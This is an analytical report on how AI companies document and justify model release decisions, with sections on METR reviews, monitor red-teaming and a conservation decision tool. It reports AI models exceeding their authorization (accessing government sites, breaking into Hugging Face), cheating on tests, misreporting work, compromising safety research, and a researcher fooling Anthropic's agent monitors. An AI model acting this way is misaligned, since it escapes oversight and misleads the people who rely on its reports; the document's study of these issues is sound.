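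The underlying model, Mythos 5, scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. But with the classifiers on, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, so the public gained little new ability to attack software. The April objection to general release therefore no longer applied, as long as the classifiers held. Anthropic concluded from its own and outside tests that breaking them was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

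Anthropic wrote in the April card that it was developing the next models for general access and the safeguards they would need, so a reader could have predicted the direction of this change. But in its account of the decision, Anthropic did not describe those safeguards, state how hard they must be to break or set a date for reconsidering. If it had promised to release a model of this kind once skilled testers had spent 500 hours failing to get a working exploit past the filters, anyone could have compared the test results with that figure in June. Without such a criterion, readers can see that the safeguards improved but have to trust Anthropic that they improved enough.

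A reader of the April card would not have expected the restrictions on biology, because Anthropic had considered the risk from new biological weapons low even under general release. By June it thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on such weapons. It still judged that the model was below the relevant threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It blocked advanced biology research in Fable 5 anyway and began a programme to give vetted users access to those functions in Mythos 5. As in April, the company went further than its threshold required, so a record of the threshold decision alone would not explain the restriction.

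Anthropic also writes that it favoured robustness and coverage in its filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and would improve precision afterwards. A filter that catches more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too, and tuning it to block fewer takes time. This is the closest thing to a comparison of options in either card's account, because Anthropic identifies the alternative (a later launch with better filters), the drawback of its choice (more needless refusals) and the deciding consideration (speed). Anthropic does not explain why speed mattered so much. The reason could have been the benefit to users, pressure from rivals or both.

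The classifiers that block work on building advanced language models raise a similar question about motive. Anthropic says it does not want to help other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. The classifiers would also hinder its competitors, and Anthropic notes that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The safety reason may be sincere and sufficient, but a fuller record would also cover the commercial one, since critics will think of it immediately.

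General release carried some risk that partner access had not. If the model were misaligned, it might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions within major governments. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as still very low. Its summary lists these two dangers but no benefit of general access.

On 11 June Anthropic changed how the filters on AI development worked and rewrote the descriptions of them throughout the June card. It listed the changes in a changelog and kept some account of the original filters where they were relevant to the model's welfare. But the current version is a flawed historical record because it mostly describes what Anthropic relied on after the change rather than at launch. Following Nygard's rule for software teams, to keep the old record and mark it as superseded, would have prevented this.

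In October, Dario Amodei gave another account, stating that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes him as writing that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The four months run from February, presumably when internal use of an early version began, to June, when Anthropic released a different model, Fable 5. The figure therefore depends on treating Fable 5 as the public form of Mythos.

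The April account of the decision doesn't mention this sacrifice. Amodei may well have had it in mind then, but by October he was defending the company's strategy, so a sentence about the lost lead in the April account would have been stronger evidence.

Anthropic may not always have controlled Fable's availability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* has one item headed "White House Pauses AI Deployment" and another headed "The Once And Future Fable", which he summarised as an attempt to build a sane formal process. The headings suggest that the government interrupted access to the model, but they don't establish what it ordered, for how long or on what grounds. While any such order applied, Anthropic's reasons for releasing Fable cannot explain who could use it. To explain that, a reader would need the order itself, including the official responsible and the conditions for lifting it.

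### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. The company had just classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity in "Path to Astra", so it understandably wanted some restriction, but the classification left several options open. Anthropic faced a similar worry twice that year and chose partner access in April and a filtered public version in June. To review OpenAI's choice, a reader needs to know who judged that restricting certain functions was enough, and why, and neither can be inferred from the classification.

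Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had also fallen short in how it reported its work to users.

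Jain then described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. If a user asks an AI agent to update a customer database and its account lacks permission, a lazy agent reports failure even if it could have asked for access, while an overreaching agent uses a colleague's password that it finds in an old file. Training that makes an agent more persistent can therefore make it more likely to exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI was turning down a real improvement.

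This is informative for a statement of a few sentences. It identifies two faults and a benefit, and explains why the benefit and one of the faults are connected. But Jain gave no figures for how often the model exceeded its authority or how often OpenAI would tolerate it, and nobody outside the company can tell what the "extremely high bar" requires. If OpenAI later released a corrected version, readers could not check whether it had met the original standard or whether OpenAI had lowered it.

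In the quoted statement, Jain also doesn't say whether OpenAI had considered giving the model to selected partners, which rule it was applying or who made the decision. Nor does Jain mention recent incidents that might have influenced the company, though CBS News describes them in the same article. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed information on the websites of two American government agencies, and during the summer models under test had broken into Hugging Face. The internal test results might have stopped the release in any year, or they might have seemed acceptable in the spring, before anyone had seen what an agent acting outside its authority could do.

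The Wall Street Journal was the first outlet to report the decision, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI had planned to explain it publicly. A developer that withholds a model has no launch to announce and may have no system card to publish, which makes it easier for its reasons to remain private.

### November: a launch at Google and a pause at Anthropic

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article mostly about reactions to Anthropic's pause. Neon was the last of four Gemini 4 models Google had released since mid-October. Google claimed that it ranked first on a coding-agent index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. A customer may learn from the ranking what Neon can do, but not why Google released it instead of offering it only to selected partners. Learning the reasons would require Google's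 own account of the release, including which of its councils reviewed the model.

Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Some news reports confused the two decisions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), for example, describes the pretraining delay as a pause on release. The delay affects a model that does not exist yet and may or may not postpone its release, while the pause keeps the public from using models that may be finished.

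*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of the training delay. Amodei said Anthropic had decided not to train its next generation of models until its alignment and security were better. It moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

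This gives a date for reconsidering, which the April card lacked, but the test is whether Anthropic is satisfied. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* mentions some progress the company reported, including separate computing systems for the most sensitive weights and more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed. The number is impressive, but readers cannot tell from it how close the company is to its standard unless they also know how many serious problems remain and how many it would accept.

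Anthropic paused releases for a different reason. Business Today reports that the company had put off general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives the same reason and also describes the pause as covering some launches. Scripps News, which carried a CNN report, describes a pause on new advanced models without limiting it to some of them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its decision, because the next general release of a frontier model would end a pause that covers all new ones but could be consistent with a pause that covers only some.

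The pause did not reverse Anthropic's 9 November releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models. On 3 December, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay had not affected the availability of Anthropic's current models either.

The press accounts of the pause don't date the decision, so it could relate to Fable 5.2 in two ways, neither of them discreditable. Anthropic may have decided on the pause after 9 November, in which case a reader would want to know what it had learned in those three weeks. Or the pause may already have been in force, and Fable 5.2 may have met a standard that other models did not. A reader would then want to know what that standard was.

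Amodei's general views cannot by themselves explain why Anthropic released some models and held back others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that essay and Fable 5.2 in November, and then announced the pause. Amodei had therefore published the same view before both releases and before the pause.

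Outsiders have debated whether the training delay was genuine. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that nobody will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. A third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices. Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

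Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay on 26 October in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. According to Tech Trenches, the S-1 describes a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of weights. The passage appears among the risks to investors, near a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. Even this critical blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a company can face legal consequences for a false statement in an S-1.

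Readers can also compare the reason in the S-1 with a later version. According to Tech Trenches, the October filing gave security as the reason. The November essay added improving alignment. The blog may have omitted part of the filing, Anthropic may have left alignment out of a text for investors, or the company may have thought of the second reason later. The reports of the release pause mention no earlier document, so readers cannot make the same comparison for the pause.

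The pause on releases is easier to verify than the training delay in one way, because anyone can see whether Anthropic launches a model. But outsiders can't tell what the company would have launched otherwise. If it had no model ready, the pause cost it nothing. Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News. A record of which models were finished and which launch dates Anthropic gave up could support this claim.

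Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent at the opening on the day of the announcement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, puts the gain at the close at 15.9 per cent. Critics could take this as a sign that caution was good publicity, though Tech Trenches notes that the shares were joining a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Neither a rise nor a fall in the price would show why Anthropic had acted weeks earlier.

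### The reasons side by side

In the table, "stated" means that the account of the decision contains a specific answer, "partly stated" that the answer is vague or incomplete, and "not found" that there is no answer. For the two system cards, the entries cover only the account of the release and the summary of risks, not the long chapters of test results. The last column is based on press reports of Amodei's essay.

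The table has no column for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon because a classification and a ranking are not enough to judge OpenAI's and Google's reasons. Either company may have explained its release well elsewhere.

| | Mythos Preview (April card) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June card) | GPT-6.1 Astra (Jain's statement) | Pause on general releases (press reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly stated: reports differ on which models |
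| Options named | Partly stated: general or partner access | Partly stated: also a later launch with more precise filters | Partly stated: release or no release | Partly stated: release or wait |
| Decisive evidence | Stated: the model exploited unknown flaws | Partly stated: filters very hard to break; no pass mark | Partly stated: two faults, no figures | Partly stated: misuse detection too weak, no figures |
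| Benefits weighed | Partly stated: partners' defensive work | Partly stated: a quicker launch; research by vetted users | Partly stated: a less "lazy" model | Partly stated: waiting is costly |
| Who decided | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| What would change it | Partly stated: new safeguards, no standard | Not found | Partly stated: meeting an undefined bar | Partly stated: better misuse detection, no standard |
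| When the reason was written | Partly stated: card dated 7 April, decision undated | Partly stated: card revised 11 June, decision undated | Partly stated: statement of 28 September, decision undated | Partly stated: essay of 30 November, decision undated |

Jain's few sentences do about as well in the table as the June card, but such a list shows only whether an answer exists, not whether anyone can check it. Readers can check Anthropic's claim about the cyber filters against a chapter of tests, but they have only Jain's word that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority too often.

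Leaving out who made the decisions is harder to excuse, because naming those people would take one line and wouldn't help an attacker. Anthropic's policy gives its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer the power to approve deployments, but they may not have made the April decision. Anthropic stressed that the policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision may not have gone through the policy's procedure. If it didn't, the directors and trustees may not have received the internal criticism that the policy would have sent them.

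A "not found" in the table means that the answer was not found in the public record. The companies may have all of these answers internally, and staff may have written detailed minutes of every meeting. Amodei acknowledged the limits of publication in September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him on Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, which already run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He was arguing for embedded evaluators, who could ask to see any minutes.

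## What independent reviewers have been able to check

A developer that writes its own documents also decides what to leave out, as Amodei conceded, so a reviewer may need to see more than the public does. Access has roughly four levels, and the higher ones help somewhat in judging a record's adequacy and much more in judging its fidelity.

| Access | Adequacy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the published reasons are specific enough to use | Only contradictions among the published documents |
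| The full report, or one with light redactions | Whether the hidden passages fill the gaps | Whether the public version is a fair summary; the company wrote both |
| Questions to staff, in writing or in interviews | What the vague passages mean | Whether the people involved give the same account, if the reviewer can choose whom to ask and they answer frankly |
| Work inside the company | Whether the material that the record cites supports it | Whether the record matches dated messages or a meeting the reviewer attended; not what people said elsewhere |

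The chair of Model K's board made the 40 firms a promise by telephone on 20 May, but the complete record of 3 June does not mention the call. An interviewer might hear of it from the chair or from one of the firms. An evaluator who had worked in the building throughout May would be more likely to learn of it, but could still miss it.

### Scores and comparisons based on public documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving a firm "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance within four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the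 process. The groups count equally towards the overall score, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent average to 34 per cent.

That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, the median was 18 and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

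Scores on the decision-making criteria were mixed. Ten of the twelve policies scored at least 50 per cent for setting out how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, and six of those scored 75 per cent. But only Microsoft scored above 50 per cent for saying who is responsible for each risk. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 per cent for having a management committee on risk, Meta scored 25 per cent, and the other ten scored zero. OpenAI shared the top score of 50 per cent for having people who can challenge management, but lost marks because its leaders can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group.

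Stelling and colleagues also conclude that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores for decision procedures. A score of 75 per cent allows for gaps, so it does not mean that the policy would identify who decides in a particular case.

The study scores companies' written commitments, not the evidence on any model, the argument for releasing it or the release decision. A policy can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and a company can ignore a policy that scores well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's policy, which came third. They published the reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers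 can check for favouritism. Anthropic's score is for an older version of its policy, version 2.2.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how openly the companies report their evidence and whether outsiders can verify it. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest test results, because those results depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer.

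The centre's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic included unfavourable results in the card but placed them quietly under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise research into AI safety. The model had also become weaker at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling self-harm. The centre calls this placement the clearest case of the company presenting the model as better than the evidence shows. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

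A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, or from 10 per cent to 70, so anyone deciding on a release needs to know both rates. The centre could establish that the card included the result, but not whether the people who approved the release had read the result or only the headline above it.

Anthropic did better than its rivals at comparing its models with competitors' and at admitting that test questions had got into its training data, although the centre found that it had stopped disclosing some details about this contamination. The centre also criticised Anthropic for adding a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. Simula reports no reply from the company.

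According to the same page, Fable became unavailable after its release because of an emergency export control directive. The American government, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone in order to comply. The June card predates the directive and so could not have covered it.

### METR's reviews of the case for Claude Opus 4.6

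METR has been able to read material that Anthropic withholds from the public. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Two reviews from 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6, show in more detail how useful this access is.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns Anthropic's argument that misaligned behaviour by its model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The reviewers read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and asked more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several exchanges. They rated each main claim on how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, how strong its reasoning was, and whether they agreed.

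METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. It fully agreed with the company's assessment of five of the eight routes to sabotage and mostly agreed on the other three. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

That doubt arose partly because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. If Anthropic's tests had missed cheating like this, they might also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

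The other main dispute was about how Anthropic had established the limits of the model's abilities. It had relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, which also supported its conclusion about the risk of automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey closely. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

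The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while putting the chance at 45 per cent, so a unanimous result would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people write any figure. It also thought that the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards low answers, and that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work.

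Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers. Three thought the replacement likely within three months, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It told the reviewers privately that one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. The accurate result was therefore fifteen answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer. METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue in the summary of its original review.

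One missing answer would hardly have changed the decision, but the error concerns fidelity, because Anthropic had misdescribed the main evidence for its conclusion. Nobody could have discovered it from the public report. Even the reviewers saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. They had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but interviewing them would have been a better test.

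METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. The reviewers replied that AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up AI progress enough to create the same dangers.

They nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though they wrote that they would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. They were persuaded by their own test results and by the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have known about those months when it released the model in February, so they help to show that its conclusion was right but not that it had good enough grounds at the time. Neither review addresses whether Anthropic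 should have released Opus 4.6, or to whom.

### How Anthropic replied, and what it controlled

In response to the sabotage review, Anthropic revised its report within three weeks. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, but still had doubts about the alignment tests. METR's public review shows that it had already dropped or softened other objections after private explanations. For example, an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of them, and Anthropic explained that staff had looked through those tasks themselves.

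The reviewers published two versions of their findings on the automated research section. The updated version leaves out the complaint about the miscount because they expected Anthropic to correct it. They advise readers to use the original. This is sensible because the original shows what the company had written before anyone challenged it.

The reviewers, unlike public readers, could also judge the redactions in the sabotage report. They considered all five justified on balance, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside and had labelled another too narrowly. The hidden material had little influence on their conclusions, so public readers can see most of what matters to the argument.

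However, Anthropic had a general right to veto the publication of both reviews, which was a serious weakness in the arrangement. METR was free to say publicly that it was carrying them out, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise to let outsiders publish their findings without interference, so all twelve received zero on that criterion.

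The reviews also had limited influence because both came out after the release of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published the first on 12 March, and the second followed on 8 May. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not. He thinks it should at least do so next time.

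### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who only responds to a company's report is limited to the risks and arguments the company chose to write about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead presents METR's own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which participated. The report also states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

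During the first half of 2026, a METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says that the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that had also read the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring.

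If Anthropic had written that its monitoring was hard to evade, an outsider with only documents could have asked for the evidence, but could not have tried to evade the monitoring as the researcher could. However, the exercise tested a safeguard, which is one piece of the evidence a release decision might cite, and did not include watching executives make that decision.

Embedded evaluators could check more. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some, which is progress on the company's September pledge, but his report doesn't show that any evaluator has followed a release decision from the first proposal to the final signature.

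The terms of the arrangement will determine how useful it is to outsiders. An evaluator who can read test logs but not the executives' messages can check the evidence but not the reasons. One who attends the meeting at which the executives sign may find that they had already decided. If the company can also veto what the evaluator publishes, the public learns only what the company allows. An evaluator who works beside the same colleagues for a year may also start to share assumptions that a visitor would question. A developer could reduce this last problem by rotating its evaluators, but each new one would have to learn about the company from scratch.

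### Whether the decider understands the documents

A reviewer can establish that a document is clear, well argued and true without finding out whether the person who signed it understood it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mattered less when nobody could write a good safety case without understanding the system. Now companies have less time to examine their systems, and staff can get AI to produce a coherent document that nobody fully understands.

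They propose two additions to a safety case. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is sufficient for the decision. Whoever writes it checks that the argument is coherent, that evidence supports it, and that it either agrees with what is known elsewhere or explains why it differs. They also list its "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are untrue but accurate enough for the purpose. In the Model K case, one would be the assumption that real attackers behave like the hired testers. That might be accurate enough for a release to 40 vetted firms but far too inaccurate for a release to the general public.

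The second addition is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decider claims to understand enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the decider faces this choice instead of the alternatives. The last item would help cover the alternatives that Brandes's ten questions omit. The decider may rely on a specialist for some parts, but must say so and justify that trust. The decider also lists what they do not understand and says whether the decision depends on it.

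For each subject, the decider has to show five abilities. The chair of Model K's board might face these questions, without notes or help from an AI system:

- Reason: why do 6 exploits in 400 attempts support a limited release?
- Explain: what would you tell a customer who asks why the public has to wait?
- Predict: what would have happened if the testers had found two more exploits?
- Challenge: how could an attacker get past both the filter and the monitoring?
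- Revise: what evidence would justify general release on 1 September?

With two more successful exploits, the model would have failed, because eight in 400 is exactly 2 per cent and the board's rule requires a rate below that. A chair who had read only a fluent summary could repeat that more than 98 per cent of attempts fail without noticing how close the result was to the limit, and might not think of the attacker with a thousand accounts. Asking the chair about both takes a few minutes and would reveal if they had signed without understanding the result.

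The five questions would not expose a false record. A chair who had promised access to the firms on 20 May could answer them all perfectly, because they test what the chair understands, not why the chair acted. Someone who prepared for the questions in July could also pass without having understood anything on 3 June.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. A team of four played the experts and the decider over 12 weeks. They began with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. The case was of little use to a customer because it assumed Google's internal oversight, which RobotCorp would not have, and because reviewers took "severe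 harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

The team added safeguards to the design and narrowed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. Barrett and colleagues regard this as their main finding, because the effort to show understanding had changed both the engineering and the decision. The result is encouraging, but an ordinary safety review might have led to the same changes, and the trial had no comparison group. The team wrote tests for the decider but never gave them to anyone, and it had not yet gathered evidence on the new controls. The trial therefore shows that people can apply much of the method, but leaves open whether the method distinguishes a decider who understands from one who does not. Bloomfield, a co-author, had devised the underlying concepts, so a trial by somebody else would be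 more convincing.

The method will be harder to apply in a large company. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Anthropic's chief executive has to approve reports hundreds of pages long, and presumably has to rely on others in the same way. If each person in the chain can honestly say they trust the next, the company could produce a complete set of statements even though only the engineers understand the argument.

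AI systems that help assess themselves further complicate independent review. Barrett and colleagues recommend that when a system can take part in its own assurance, the safety case should address how far readers can trust the resulting documents. Anthropic's August Risk Report, with its review by Claude, is an obvious candidate for such a discussion.

The paper also leaves open who should examine the decider and how demanding the examination should be. An embedded evaluator could do it before the decider signs, but a chief executive has little reason to take the examination unless the board or a regulator requires it.

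## How conservation organisations document decisions

Conservation organisations record their decisions largely for their own future staff. Christie notes in *Helping practitioners to make and document conservation decisions* that many people in the field work on short contracts. When they leave, their organisations often lose the reasons for their choices, and their successors have to repeat the work. Nygard designed his format for software teams to solve much the same problem.

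The evidence that conservationists need is also scattered. Mongabay's *Conservation community failing to use evidence to make decisions, scientists say* (2017) covers an article by William Sutherland and Claire Wordley of the University of Cambridge, who reported that intuition, personal experience and anecdote remained central to conservation even though scientists were publishing a growing number of studies. Many managers cannot easily read those studies. Walsh, Dicks and Sutherland (2014), in *The effect of scientific evidence on conservation practitioners’ management decisions*, note that most are in subscription journals and that finding and digesting them takes time and skill. By January 2025 the Cambridge group Conservation Evidence (2025) had summarised more than 9,000 studies of almost 4,000 conservation actions in a free database.

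A good summary may still not fit the site. *Use of evidence in decision-making by practitioners* gives the example of a wetland that needs both livestock grazing and control of the water level, and notes that managers usually have to adapt even a single technique to local circumstances. The manager of such a wetland can learn only part of what they need to know from a study of one technique, perhaps carried out in another country.

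People may also agree about the facts but want different things. *A practical conservation tool to combine diverse types of evidence* (Christie, Downey and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute over geese that damage crops. A government could allow more sport hunting or lift a ban on licensed culling. Hunting brings in revenue and pleases local businesses, while culling gives more control over how many geese die but may be politically difficult. A more accurate count of the geese would not determine which of these considerations should matter most.

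### The Evidence-to-Decision tool

Christie and colleagues developed the Evidence-to-Decision tool to guide conservation managers through a decision and produce a record of it. They adapted it from a framework for medical decisions. Most of its testers were team leaders, area managers and reserve managers. Users define the context, gather the evidence and then decide, either online or in an offline template. Christie and colleagues illustrate these three steps with a hypothetical warden who wants to reduce the number of natterjack toads killed on a road through a nature reserve.

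In the first step, the user describes the problem, the species or habitat concerned and the result they want. They also record background, such as the location and the interested parties, and constraints, such as the law, the budget and their organisation's values. For the toads, the interested parties would include the local council and the residents who use the road. The stated goal determines which actions are worth considering. In an example from Conservation Evidence, a manager has to decide whether the goal is to control mink or to conserve water voles, which mink eat. The first goal leaves the manager little choice but to trap mink, while the second also allows for improving the voles' habitat.

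In the second step, the user lists possible actions before assessing any of them, to avoid overlooking a good one. The guidance suggests, for example, imagining that the obvious options are unavailable. The warden considers tunnels under the road, barrier fencing along it, and people who carry toads across. The user then fills in the same fields for each action. The table gives the warden's entries for tunnels.

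| Field | Entry for tunnels | Score | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies | 32 studies, most of which found fewer amphibian deaths on roads; some animals became trapped in tunnels and died | Trade-off between benefits and harms | Moderate |
| The organisation's own data | A trial tunnel under the old road recorded no natterjacks | Ineffective | Moderate |
| Undocumented knowledge | The warden of a neighbouring reserve had seen no toads use its tunnels; the user's own experience on other reserves was similar | Ineffective | Moderate |
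| Financial cost | £300 to £900 a metre for a ten-metre tunnel, which is a lot for a small budget | Low cost-effectiveness | Moderate |
| Wider effects | Tunnels could kill some other animals and save many more | Trade-off | Moderate |
| Acceptability | Deaths in the tunnels could harm the reserve's reputation and put volunteers off | Low | Moderate |
| Feasibility | Probably beyond the budget | Low | High |
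| Possible modifications | A different design might kill fewer animals | Moderate potential | Moderate |

The user chooses each score from a fixed scale. For effectiveness, the scale runs from "harmful" through "ineffective" to "highly effective", with separate options for a trade-off and for "unsure". If the user has no evidence for a field, they record that and account for the extra uncertainty later.

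Practitioners' knowledge has its own field and is rated on the same scale as published research. Christie and colleagues chose this design because they regard local knowledge as equally valuable and think managers distrust general advice from scientists who don't know the site. In the toad case, practitioners' knowledge lowers the warden's estimate of how well tunnels would work. Most of the 32 studies found fewer deaths on roads, though some animals died in the tunnels. The warden concludes that tunnels would probably do little at this site, citing these mixed findings, the unsuccessful trial, the neighbour's remark and experience on other reserves.

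A critic could reasonably object that the trial tunnel may have been in the wrong place, and that a warden who sees toads on the road at night may not see the ones underneath it. The critic can raise these objections only because the record lists the three kinds of evidence separately. A note saying "tunnels don't work for natterjacks" would have hidden how little local evidence there was. The certainty scores are less helpful, since the warden rates 32 studies and the impressions of two wardens as equally certain.

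The tool also records values less well than costs. Users can give the date, currency and source of a cost, so readers can check it. Christie and colleagues define acceptability as how well an action fits the values of the people affected, but leave the organisation to find out what those values are, for instance through consultations or focus groups. If the warden has held neither, the entry on volunteers records only how the warden thinks they would feel.

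In the third step, the user sees the scores for all the actions side by side, in cells coloured by certainty. The tool does not add the scores up. Christie and colleagues suggest that users first ask whether the evidence is certain enough to act on, since doing nothing may be best. They can then drop actions that are too expensive, not feasible or unacceptable to the people affected, and weigh up the rest. The user writes down which actions they chose and rejected, why, and what will happen next.

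The warden chooses fencing because it should work if it is high enough and in the right places, and should be cheaper than tunnels and quicker to get approved. The warden rejects tunnels because they could kill amphibians and other animals, would exceed the budget and would take too long to get approved. Carrying toads across the road has not prevented populations from declining elsewhere, and it might take volunteers away from more important work. The next steps are to settle the height, material, length and position of the fence, obtain permission, test it in the next migration season, compare the deaths with those of earlier years and publish the result.

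The user can then download a report of everything they entered, including the context, the evidence and scores for each action, the justification and the next steps. A successor can read in it why the reserve has no tunnels, and reconsider if somebody comes up with a better tunnel design. Christie and colleagues hope organisations will collect these reports in "decision libraries". In the toad case, though, the warden doesn't set a number of deaths at which the fence would count as a failure, so the successor would have to choose one.

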